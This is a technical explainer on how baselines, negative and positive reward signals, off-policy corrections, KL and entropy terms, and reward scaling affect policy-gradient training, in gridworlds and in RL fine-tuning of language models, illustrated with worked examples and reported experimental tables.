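With lower baselines, the policy lost its randomness sooner and often had a lower final return. When the baseline was one unit too low, the learner got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines tended to give higher returns, but the policies stayed too random to become fully optimal.

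The plain gradient gave mixed results. In a smaller grid with a near goal worth 0.8 and a far one worth 1, low baselines sped up learning but sometimes led to the wrong goal. In the four rooms, raising or lowering the baseline by a fixed amount made little difference. When Chung and colleagues instead scaled the change to the size of the advantages, the higher baselines kept the policy more random, as expected, but this lowered the return. They say they don't fully understand the differences between the two methods. A higher baseline makes a learner explore more, which helps if the learner would otherwise settle on a policy too soon but hurts if it is already learning a good one.

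### Forcing the learner to sample every action

Lock-in can happen only when a learner draws its actions from the policy it is updating. Chung and colleagues prove that the natural gradient reaches the best action with any bounded baseline if a separate sampling rule keeps trying every action. To keep the average update correct, the learner then divides by μ(a), the action's probability under this rule, instead of π(a). The smallest sampling probability can shrink over time, but only more slowly than 1/√t.

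In the two-action example with signals of 2 and 1, suppose the policy puts almost all its probability on the worse action, but the sampling rule still draws the better one 10% of the time. Each draw of the better action raises θ by 2α/0.1 = 20α, and each draw of the worse one lowers it by α/0.9, or about 1.1α. Over ten steps with one draw of the better action and nine of the worse, θ rises by 20α and falls by 10α, so the learner recovers even though it never receives a negative signal. The drawback is that the learner has to keep taking an action that there may be good reason to avoid.

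## Learning from successes and from failures in language models

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step. A positive signal identifies a token to prefer, but a negative signal identifies only one to avoid, so its effect depends on which other tokens gain the probability that token loses.

### Raising and lowering one token

Suppose the model chooses among four tokens, A to D, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. With a step size of 1, a signal of +1 raises the sampled token's preference by one minus its probability and lowers every other token's preference by that token's probability. A signal of −1 does the reverse.

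| Update | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Raise A | 67% | 18% | 11% | 4% |
| Lower A | 32% | 43% | 19% | 6% |
| Raise D | 39% | 28% | 16% | 16% |
| Lower D | 58% | 28% | 12% | 1% |

Raising A's probability takes probability from all the other tokens, including any that would also have led to a right answer, while lowering it gives probability to all of them. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) point out that when A is lowered, the other preferences rise in proportion to the tokens' current probabilities, so the model shifts toward tokens it already rated as plausible. The probabilities shift even more strongly than the preferences toward the most likely of these tokens. B held 60% of the probability outside A, but it receives 76% of what A loses.

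The update is small when the model is confident. A token with a probability of 99% loses only 0.01 from its preference, so penalizing a wrong answer does little damage to the ordinary grammar it contains, but also does little to correct confident mistakes.

Lowering the probability of an unlikely token, such as D, instead raises A the most and makes the model's choices less random. The usual measure of this randomness is *entropy*, which is highest when all tokens are equally likely. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, saw the same pattern in training. Giving extra weight to unlikely tokens reduced entropy when the tokens came from wrong answers and increased it when they came from right ones.

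### Two baselines for the same reward

Several groups have trained models on only their right answers or only their wrong ones. With fresh answers, these two methods have the same average update. Because ∇log π averages zero over the policy's own answers, as in Williams's theorem, the part from right answers and the part from wrong answers must cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{right}}\nabla\log\pi\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{wrong}}\nabla\log\pi\right]$$

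The average update from raising the probability of right answers equals the average update from lowering the probability of wrong ones. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, training on successes alone is equivalent to using a baseline of 0, which gives a committal learner, and training on failures alone is equivalent to using a baseline of 1, which gives a non-committal one. Differences in what they learn come from noise in individual samples and from departures from the ideal case, such as reusing answers or dividing by their length.

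Zhu and colleagues compared the two on 7,500 math problems, with eight answers per problem and signals of +1 and −1. They had to switch off advantage normalization, which would have removed the signal. Their main measure was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The results for the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B were:

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
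|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |

With one attempt, the model trained on failures nearly matched the ones trained on everything. With 256 attempts, it matched or beat every other model in the table. The model trained on successes improved on single attempts but lost variety. With four attempts on MATH, it scored 81.6, already below the untrained model's 83.7. The AIME results at 256 attempts are less informative because the test has 30 problems and the model trained on failures leads GRPO by only one.

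Entropy fell quickly when models trained only on successes and stayed close to the untrained model's when they trained only on failures. This fits the baseline account. With a baseline of 0, a model that already solves a problem nearly every time is still reinforced for whichever right answers it happens to sample, so it can drift toward a few of them. With a baseline of 1, only wrong answers produce updates, so the updates stop once the model makes no more mistakes.

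A second model, Qwen3-4B, can reason at length in a "thinking" mode, which Zhu and colleagues switched off. Training on failures raised its single-attempt score on MATH to 94.0, close to the 94.5 it reaches in thinking mode. Training on successes did not improve the score. In this case the model was already capable of the better behavior, and making its usual answers less likely was enough to bring it out.

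### When the right answer is unlikely

In the four-token example, suppose A is wrong. If B is right, lowering A's probability once raises B's from 30% to 43%. If D is right, lowering A's probability once raises D's only from 5% to 6%, whereas sampling D once by chance would raise it to 16%. A model should therefore learn much less from failures when it gives the right answer a low probability.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested this by comparing tasks that their models already did fairly well with tasks they almost always failed. They trained with DAPO and then left out either the right or the wrong answers when computing the update. SynLogic is a collection of synthetic logic puzzles, and Operation is a reasoning test. The scores are percentages:

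| Model and test | Untrained | Both | Successes only | Failures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 68.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 24.8 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 13.0 | 0.0 |

On the puzzles, training only on successes improved the models a good deal and training only on failures did not improve them, but training on both worked far better than either alone. On the easier tasks, training only on successes and training only on failures gave similar results.

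The noise in the updates supports the same conclusion. If the success rate is p and gradients are of similar size, the average squared update is proportional to p when the model learns only from successes and to 1 − p when it learns only from failures. At a success rate of 1.5%, the average squared update is therefore about 66 times as large for failures, although the average update is the same. The imbalance in this experiment was smaller, because DAPO is designed to drop groups in which every answer is wrong. Still, a baseline of 0 is close to the expected reward when the model nearly always fails, as a baseline of 1 is when it nearly always succeeds.

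Memorized test questions may also explain good results with Qwen models. Given the first 80% of a MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B completed the rest word for word 40% of the time. But Wu and colleagues found no word-for-word completions for Operation, where training on failures still helped Llama, so memorization can't be the whole explanation.

### Longer answers and more checking

When training lowers the probability of a wrong answer, it also lowers the probability of the token that ended it. Some of that probability can move to tokens that continue the response, such as "Wait" followed by another check of the result. Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *e3* that this is how training on failures leads a model to search for longer.

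In a simple version of the argument, each attempt within an answer fails independently with probability q, and the model recognizes a right result. After k attempts, it still fails with probability q^k. If q is 80%, ten attempts bring the failure rate down to about 11%. If the model can't tell right results from wrong ones, further attempts help little, and only a better first guess helps.

Setlur and colleagues compared GRPO with a version that ignores negative advantages. One task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. Checking an equation is much easier than finding one. Without negative advantages, entropy collapsed, and the number of checks and the length of the answers stopped growing. On multiplication, which the model was bad at checking, negative advantages helped far less. The GRPO version they used normalizes by tokens,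 so the bias toward long wrong answers described earlier is unlikely to explain the difference in length.

Tang and colleagues also found that answers grew longer when the model learned only from failures and shorter when it learned only from successes. Learning only from failures gave the highest share of short word sequences in the model's answers that had never appeared before in training. Learning only from successes gave the highest share of sequences already seen in correct answers.

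### When one side does damage

Tang and colleagues trained three language models for 300 steps, and only Qwen2.5-7B-Math improved when it learned from successes alone or failures alone, though less than when it learned from both. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, got worse with either. With successes only, Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess the answer without working through the problem. With failures only, its reward fluctuated without lasting progress, and it eventually produced garbled characters because repeatedly lowering the probability of likely tokens had made irrelevant ones more likely.

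These results limit Zhu and colleagues' finding more than they contradict it. Even on the math-trained Qwen model, Tang and colleagues found that training on failures alone kept pass@32 only about level with DAPO. Zhu and colleagues themselves report that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps on failures alone. Multiplying the signal from right answers by 0.1, instead of dropping it, prevented the decline. With 0/1 rewards, this weighting corresponds to a fixed baseline of about 0.91. Training this way matched PPO's 76.6 on single attempts at MATH and reached 96.7 at 256 attempts.

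The best weighting probably varies from one setting to another. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Math, giving right answers half the weight of wrong ones worked best. Doubling the weight of right answers had much the same effect as halving the weight of wrong ones, so the ratio of the weights mattered more than their absolute sizes.

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) compares the main directions of the gradient in each layer of a network. The gradient from answers with negative advantages was substantially closer to the full update than the gradient from answers with positive ones. This suggests that failures determine much of the update's direction. Updates in that direction don't necessarily improve the model, as the SynLogic results show.

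### Old answers make the baseline part of the goal

Generating answers takes a lot of compute, so many systems use each batch for several updates or store answers for later. Tang and colleagues, for example, made 16 updates per batch. By the last update, the answers come from a slightly outdated policy. The average of ∇log π is zero only over answers from the current policy, so the baseline no longer cancels when the answers come from an older one.

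Take the choice between A, which pays 10, and B, which pays 11. Suppose the stored data contain each action half the time, and the learner trains on them without any correction. If p is the current probability of B, the average update to θ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(11-b)(1-p) - (10-b)\,p\right]$$

The policy settles where this is zero, or moves to one extreme if it can't be zero:

| Baseline | Final probability of B |
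|---|---|
| 0 | 52% |
| 9 | 67% |
| 9.9 | 92% |
| 10.5 | 100% |
| 12 | 100% if it starts above one third, 0% if it starts below |

With fresh data, the average update would favor B under all of these baselines, but with old data the policy that the learner moves toward depends on the baseline.

The last row shows the danger of negative signals. With a baseline of 12, both actions have negative advantages. If B has a probability of 20%, each stored B lowers θ by 0.8 and each stored A raises it by 0.4. Half the stored actions are B, so B becomes even less likely. A learner using its own samples would soon stop drawing B and therefore stop penalizing it. The stored data keep supplying B, so θ falls without limit, by about half a unit per step as B's probability approaches zero. In a neural network, such updates keep changing weights that good answers also depend on.

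The standard correction is the reweighting mentioned earlier, which multiplies each answer's contribution to the update by an *importance weight*, the answer's current probability divided by its old one. But a long answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes compound and a few answers dominate the update. For a 1,000-token answer, the weight is about 21,000 if each token has become 1% more likely and about 0.00004 if each has become 1% less likely.

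### AsymRE and TOPR

Charles Arnal and colleagues proposed asymmetric REINFORCE, or AsymRE, in 2025. It leaves out importance weights and lowers the baseline, which makes training on old data safer by putting more emphasis on good answers. They prove that if the baseline is below the expected reward of the policy that produced the data, the trained policy improves on that older one.

The example shows how the guarantee works. Let μ(a) be the probability of action a in the data and r̄ the expected reward there, which is 10.5. When the baseline is below every reward, the policy settles at

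$$\pi(a) = \mu(a)\,\frac{r(a)-b}{\bar r-b}$$

and its expected reward is r̄ plus the variance of the rewards divided by r̄ − b. With a baseline of 9, that is 10.5 + 0.25/1.5 = 10.67. With a baseline of 0, it is only 10.52. A lower baseline is therefore safer but improves the policy less, because it stays closer to imitating the data.

The same formula, with rewards of 0 and 1 and a baseline of 0, describes training on old successes alone. The policy learns to give the right answers found in the data, in the same proportions. Training on old failures alone sets the baseline at 1. The guarantee doesn't hold there, because 1 is above the expected reward of any policy that makes mistakes. Arnal and colleagues conclude that learners can safely use both successes and failures when the data is fresh, but should emphasize successes when it is old. Their experiments on simple choice problems and on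 language models support this.

Nicolas Le Roux and colleagues introduced tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR) the same year. It gives answers with positive signals a weight of 1, however old they are, and gives answers with negative signals their importance weight, capped at 1. If the old policy gave a wrong answer 10% of the time and the current one gives it 0.1% of the time, the weight is 0.01, so the penalty shrinks as the answer becomes rarer. Positive signals don't need to be reduced this way, because a probability can't rise above 1. The baseline still matters in TOPR, since it determines which answers count as positive and how strongly the positive and negative answers affect the update.

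### The baseline under a KL penalty

Another approach adds a *KL penalty*, which charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy. For one answer, the reward after the charge is

$$r(a) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

where β sets the price. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, ask when the best policy stays where it is under updates from old data. They prove that this requires either importance weights for whole answers or a KL penalty with one particular baseline, the *optimal soft value*. This is the expected reward of the best policy after the KL charge.

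For example, suppose A has reward 0 and B has reward 1, with β = 1 and a reference policy that chooses each half the time. The best policy under the penalty chooses B with probability 73%. Subtracting the penalty gives 1 − log(0.73/0.5) for B and 0 − log(0.27/0.5) for A, both equal to 0.62. With a baseline of 0.62, every signal is zero and the policy does not change, whatever mixture of A and B the data contain. With a baseline of 0.12, both signals are +0.5. Their effects would cancel on average over fresh samples from the policy, but a dataset that is 90% A would pull the policy toward A.

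A designer doesn't need to know the soft value in advance. At the best policy, all answers have the same value after the KL charge is subtracted, so the average over a group of answers equals the soft value. This gives a theoretical reason for using group-mean baselines with old data, provided the mean includes the KL charge. The condition only ensures that a learner already at the best policy stays there. To guarantee that a learner gets close to it, Cao and colleagues assume that the data cover every policy the learner might consider.

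Deliberately shifting the baseline weakens that assumption. Lowering it by δ adds δ∇log π to the update for every stored answer, which makes the answer more likely regardless of its reward. This added term is plain imitation, and it discourages the policy from moving to answers that the data hardly cover. Cao and colleagues show that a constant shift in the baseline can implement *pessimism*, the principle of being cautious where data are scarce. The guarantee then requires only that the data cover the policy used for comparison. However, the policy that was best under the original objective is generally no longer a stationary point.

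### Why clipping depends on the sign

PPO and GRPO usually handle slightly old answers by clipping. They compute the ratio ρ of a token's current probability to its probability when the model generated it, and then maximize

$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\right)$$

With ε = 0.2, the sign of the advantage A determines when a token still affects the update:

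| Ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Update | No update |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Update | Update |
| Above 1.2 | No update | Update |

The rule stops updates that have already moved a token's probability far enough, but allows updates that would undo a move in the wrong direction. The probability of a good token stops rising once it is 20% above its old value, and the probability of a bad token stops falling once it is 20% below. The second limit prevents the endless penalties of the earlier example, as long as the ratio is still measured against the policy that produced the data.

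The size of an update is proportional to ρ, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. This weight never exceeds 1.2 when the advantage is positive, but it has no upper limit when the advantage is negative. A token with a negative advantage that has become five times as likely therefore gets a weight of five.

Clipping also restricts rare tokens more often than common ones. According to a derivation in *What are Key Factors*, the variance of the ratio after a small update is roughly proportional to (1 − π)², where π is the token's old probability. This makes the variance 361 times as large for a token at 5% as for one at 95%. For right answers, the updates lost to clipping are mostly increases to unlikely tokens, the kind that raise entropy in the four-token example. DAPO therefore raises the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28. *What are Key Factors* proposes a wider clipping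 range for tokens whose ratios vary more. With 16 updates per batch, this gave an average of 38.7% on six math tests, compared with 36.0% for DAPO.

Clipping can change the direction of an update because it removes some tokens from the sum. Zhu and colleagues argue that it leaves the direction unchanged, but that is true only of individual tokens that pass the filter. *What are Key Factors* measured an angle of about 47° between the clipped update and one from fresh answers, although the two were of similar size.

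BAPO, which Zhiheng Xi and colleagues published in 2025, adjusts the clipping limits during training. They found that negative advantages tended to dominate updates from old data, which suppressed useful behavior and could make gradients explode. For each batch, BAPO raises the limits step by step until positive advantages contribute a chosen share of the update. Raising the upper limit lets the probabilities of more good tokens keep rising, while raising the lower limit, say from 0.8 to 0.9, stops the penalties on bad tokens sooner.

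BAPO increases the influence of successes on training, while Zhu and colleagues got their best overall results by cutting the weight of successes to a tenth. The age of the data may explain much of the difference. Zhu and colleagues made only four updates per batch, on a model that already solved most MATH problems. BAPO is designed for training that reuses much older answers, where a negative signal can keep lowering the probability of an answer the model has already stopped giving.

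## Reward scale in entropy bonuses, KL penalties and step sizes

Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged if the learner maximizes only reward. Many learners also receive a bonus for acting randomly or a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. These terms don't grow with the rewards, so the reward scale sets how much randomness, or how much similarity to the reference, the learner gives up for a better result.

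### The best policy under a KL penalty

In the earlier example with a KL penalty, the best policy chose the better of two answers 73% of the time. That figure comes from a general formula, which *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives step by step. For a single prompt, the learner maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where y runs over the possible answers. The second sum is the KL divergence, which is zero if the policy matches the reference and positive otherwise. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise J, so the derivative with respect to π(y) must be the same for every answer:

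$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) = \text{constant}$$

Solving for π(y) and choosing the constant so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that only π* maximizes J. It rewrites J as β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero only if π equals π*.

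Adding c to every reward multiplies every exponential by the same factor, e^(c/β), which also multiplies Z and so cancels. Multiplying every reward by k has the same effect as dividing β by k. With two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy, the formula gives:

| Rewards of A and B | β | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 73% |
| −11 and −10 | 1 | 73% |
| 0 and 0.1 | 1 | 52% |
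| 0 and 10 | 1 | 99.995% |
| 0 and 10 | 10 | 73% |

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the optimum as the reference policy with an exponential tilt toward reward. Two answers with the same reward therefore keep the relative odds they had under the reference, however large that reward is. An answer that the reference rarely gives needs a large reward gap to become common. If B starts at 1% instead of 50%, a gap of 1 with β = 1 raises it only to 2.7%, and reaching 50% takes a gap of about 4.6.

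*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to work on control theory by Todorov (2007) and Kappen (2005), and finds that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. The paper also shows that when there are infinitely many answers, an optimum exists only if the average of e^(r/β) under the reference is finite. An upper limit on the rewards guarantees this, even if penalties are unlimited. So although the level of the rewards cancels, there may be no optimum if the rewards have no upper limit.

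A policy that maximizes the KL-regularized objective can still earn less than the maximum reward. With rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 1, the best policy under this objective gives the worse answer 27% of the time, however long training continues. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) warns that a learner that does very well on this objective may not do as well on ordinary reward.

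### KL penalties in language-model training

The effect of reward scale on a language model depends on where the KL penalty enters the calculation. Cao and colleagues subtract the penalty from the reward before comparing answers within a group, so multiplying the rewards by ten cuts the penalty's relative weight to a tenth.

The original GRPO normalizes only the rewards and subtracts the KL penalty from the objective separately. Rewards of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 10, so the reward scale no longer affects the trade-off between reward and KL penalty. The trade-off now depends on σ, the standard deviation of rewards within the group. Dividing the reward by σ and using a KL coefficient of β is equivalent, apart from the overall size of the update, to leaving the reward alone and using a coefficient of βσ. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. If the model solves a prompt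 with rewards of 0 and 1 half the time, σ is 0.5 and the effective coefficient is 0.02. At a success rate of 99%, σ is about 0.1 and the effective coefficient is about 0.004. The penalty is therefore weakest, relative to reward, on prompts that the model almost always solves or almost always fails. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, the advantages are zero and only the KL penalty is left, so the update pulls the policy back toward the reference.

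DAPO and Dr. GRPO leave out the KL penalty. DAPO's developers argue that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. Their step-by-step comparison of techniques didn't test this choice, so DAPO's good results are weak evidence about whether the penalty helps or hurts.

With the KL penalty, the best policy keeps some probability on every answer the reference policy might give. Cao and colleagues point out that expected reward alone is linear in the probabilities of the answers, so without the penalty the best policy typically puts all the probability on the answers with the highest reward. The reward scale then can't affect which policy is best, but it can still affect training by changing the step size.

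### Reward scale as temperature

An entropy bonus works the same way. The entropy of a choice among n actions is log n minus the KL divergence from choosing them all equally often, so a bonus for entropy is a KL penalty with a uniform reference, plus a constant. Learning with this bonus is called *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the objective as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\left(r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\right)\right]$$

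where ℋ is the entropy and α is the *temperature*. In a task with one step, the best policy chooses each action in proportion to e^(r/α). Over several steps, the action's value takes the place of the reward, and that value includes the entropy bonuses the learner expects to collect later. Since only the ratio of reward to temperature matters, doubling the rewards is equivalent to halving α.

In the original version of SAC, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (*Soft Actor-Critic*, 2018) used this equivalence by fixing the temperature at 1 and adjusting the reward scale for each task. They multiplied rewards by 5 for Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, by 10 for one version of Humanoid and by 20 for another. On Ant, a simulated four-legged body, if the rewards were too small, the policy stayed almost uniformly random and barely used them. If they were too large, the agent learned quickly at first,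 but then its policy became nearly deterministic and got stuck at a poor solution. They reported that the reward scale was the only setting that needed tuning in practice.

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, removed most of this tuning later the same year. A suitable temperature depends on the size of the rewards, which differs between tasks and also grows as the policy improves. So instead of fixing the temperature, the designer chooses a target for the average entropy, and the learner adjusts α after each update:

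$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + \lambda\left(\mathcal{H}_{\text{target}} - \mathcal{H}\right)$$

Here λ is a step size. α rises when the policy is less random than the target, which makes randomness more valuable, and falls when the policy is too random. In the two-action example, suppose the target is 0.58, the entropy of a 73% to 27% choice. α then settles at 1 for a reward gap of 1 and at 10 for a gap of 10, and B's probability is 73% in both cases. The target applies to the average over all the states the learner visits, so the policy can still be more random where the actions are about equally good.

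In the experiments, with five runs per task, automatic temperature tuning worked on all the simulated bodies, so nobody had to tune the temperature separately for each one. The method also taught a real four-legged robot to walk in about two hours, where repeated tuning runs would have taken a lot of time. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) calls automatic temperature tuning a key advance in recent maximum-entropy methods.

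Automatic tuning of the temperature α fixes the amount of randomness, so it discards the absolute size of the reward differences, as normalizing advantages does. If B is better than A by only 0.001, α falls to 0.001 and the learner still chooses B 73% of the time. With a fixed temperature of 1, it would choose A and B almost equally often.

### Bonuses and charges for every step

Because the learner receives the entropy bonus at every step, the bonus also rewards longer episodes. Suppose a gridworld has four possible moves and gives a reward of −1 per step until the learner reaches the goal. Moving at random has an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39, per step. With a bonus weight of α = 1, each random step is worth −1 + 1.39 = +0.39, so the learner does better to stay away from the goal. With α = 0.5, each random step is worth about −0.31, and wandering forever is worse than finishing. Multiplying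 the rewards by ten would also fix the problem at α = 1. This is the survival bias described earlier, but here it comes from the bonus rather than the task's rewards.

For continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, the bonus can be negative because entropy is computed from a probability density. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has entropy log w, which is negative if w is less than 1. If the action is an angle, measuring it in degrees instead of radians adds log 57.3, or about 4.05, to the entropy of every step. In an endless task this only shifts all returns by the same amount, but if episodes can end early, it can change the best policy at a fixed temperature. The usual entropy target in SAC is minus the number of action dimensions, which is −6 for HalfCheetah. When the policy meets that target, the entropy term lowers the reward on average at each step, which makes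 ending an episode more attractive.

The KL divergence from a reference policy is never negative, so a KL penalty never adds reward for continuing an episode. If the policy keeps differing from the reference, the total penalty grows with the length of the episode.

### Step sizes and Adam

Even without an entropy or KL term, plain gradient steps grow with the reward scale. Most deep networks instead learn with Adam, an optimizer that keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient and a running average v of its square. It then changes the parameter by

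$$\text{step size}\times\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Multiplying every gradient by k multiplies both m and √v by k, so the factor cancels unless the gradients are small compared with ε. With a step size of 0.001 and a gradient that stays constant, the changes are:

| Gradient | Plain gradient step | Adam, ε = 0.001 | Adam, ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | 0.00009 | 0.00099 |
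| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00099 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

In *Return-based Scaling*, Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) measured this effect on 12 Atari games with ε = 0.001. Adam made the updates from all large losses about the same size, but losses below roughly 1 led to smaller updates.

Adam also takes time to adapt when the reward scale changes during training. At the usual settings, √v takes almost 14,000 updates to shrink a thousandfold. If the agent moves from a part of the task with large rewards to one with small rewards, Adam's steps are much too short until √v has shrunk to match.

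Another limit is that Adam rescales only the sum of the gradients. Suppose a policy, a critic and an entropy bonus share a network, and their gradients for some parameter are 1, 1 and 0.1. If rewards become ten times as large, the first two gradients become 10 each, while the third stays at 0.1. Adam restores the total to its usual size, but the entropy bonus's share falls from about 5% to 0.5%. It falls further once the critic's last layer has grown, because the critic's gradient is then larger still.

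Adam also doesn't reduce how far the critic's parameters have to move. If values are a thousand times as large, some of the weights or biases that produce them have to grow too, but each step stays the same size. The Atari game Skiing gives a large negative reward at every step, and Schaul and colleagues found that the average value estimate could take 500 million frames to become accurate. When they initialized the critic's final bias to the average return, the agent passed human-level play in under 2 billion frames, whereas Agent57, a much more elaborate agent, had needed 78 billion. Schaul and colleagues call this result preliminary, and it comes from three runs per setting on one unusual game. It shows that the reward level can greatly change how a learner progresses even when its updates are the right size.

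Many systems also limit the length of the gradient before they pass it to the optimizer, and this makes absolute size matter again. Suppose two batches give gradients of length 0.3 and 3, and the limit is 1:

| Rewards | Gradient lengths | After the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Divided by 10 | 0.03 and 0.3 | 0.03 and 0.3 |
| Original | 0.3 and 3 | 0.3 and 1 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 3 and 30 | 1 and 1 |

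If rewards are so large that the gradients from every batch exceed a limit on their norm, clipping shrinks them all to the same size. A batch full of surprising outcomes then moves the policy no further than an ordinary one. Adam can cancel a factor common to both batches' gradients, but it can't restore the ratio between them. This may be partly why raw Atari rewards worked so badly for the actor-critic agent of Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, which clipped its gradients this way.

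### Return-based scaling

Schaul and colleagues proposed dividing the temporal-difference errors by a number σ computed from the rewards and returns:

$$\sigma^2 = \operatorname{Var}[R] + \operatorname{Var}[\gamma]\;\mathbb{E}[G^2]$$

The formula estimates the typical size of the errors early in training. In it, R is the reward, G is the return, and γ is the discount factor, which has a variance because it is set to zero on the last step of an episode. Unlike PopArt, which Luo tested on Catch, this method has no settings to tune and doesn't change the network's weights.

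Dividing by σ corrects fully for a common factor, since multiplying the rewards by ten also multiplies σ by ten, but it does not correct for a shift in the same way. In undiscounted episodes of 100 steps, with independent rewards that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, σ is about 1.2. If every reward rises by 10, σ becomes about 58, so the differences between rewards count for about 47 times less in each update. This is sensible early in training, when most of the error comes from the reward level and the critic has to learn how many steps are left, but it means that the learner does not rely on reward differences alone. In an endless task with a constant discount factor, the term in σ² that depends on the size of the returns disappears, so a shift has no effect on σ.

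Schaul and colleagues tested return-based scaling on 57 Atari games, with one run per game. Without scaling, the losses differed between games by up to ten orders of magnitude. Scaling brought them into a narrow range but made no meaningful difference to the scores of an agent with a single value output. They attribute this mainly to Adam, which was already evening out the updates. When they replaced Adam with plain gradient steps, the agent's scores stayed close to those of random play at every learning rate they tried.

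The result was very different for an agent with ten value outputs, which combined five discount factors with clipped and full rewards. A separate rule chose which output controlled the agent in each episode. The ten outputs brought almost no benefit over one without scaling, but performance rose substantially when scaling was added. The losses differed by a factor of about 100 across discount factors and by even more between clipped and full rewards, so the largest ones dominated the training of the shared network. Part of the ten-output agent's advantage probably came from being able to pursue clipped rewards, but it got that advantage only when the losses were balanced. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that Adam can compensate for a scale shared by all losses but not for differences in scale between them.

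### When normalization magnifies noise

Dividing by a measured spread is risky when there is little left to measure. Suppose A and B are equally likely, their rewards have random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the baseline is exactly right. The table shows the average update to B's log-odds and the size of the random part, with a step size of 1:

| True gap between A and B | Average, not divided | Noise, not divided | Average, divided | Noise, divided |
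|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.50 |

Dividing by the spread doesn't change the signal-to-noise ratio. But as the gap shrinks until the choice hardly matters, the random part of each normalized update grows from 0.10 to 0.50. Without the division, the random part would stay at 0.05.

Schaul and colleagues demonstrate an extreme case with a linear predictor whose inputs are random and whose correct output is always zero. Ordinary gradient steps solve this easily. Dividing the errors by their own recent size sped up learning at first, but it magnified the errors more and more as they shrank, until a single instability made the error about a thousand times larger. The cycle repeated, and the weights never settled. Return-based scaling avoids this because the spread of the rewards does not shrink as the critic improves.

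GRPO has some protection from this problem when rewards are 0 or 1. In a mixed group of eight answers, σ is at least 0.33, so dividing by it magnifies differences by a factor of at most about three. In a group of 64, the limit is about eight. Graded scores have no such limit, as in the earlier case of the small bonus for brevity.

DreamerV3, an agent that trains its policy on sequences imagined by a learned model of the environment, puts a floor under the divisor. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) lists percentile-based return normalization among the techniques that let the agent use the same settings in every domain. The settings reproduced in *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) define the range S as the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns, smoothed over time, with a limit of 1. The advantage is then

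$$\hat A = \frac{G - V(s)}{\max(1, S)}$$

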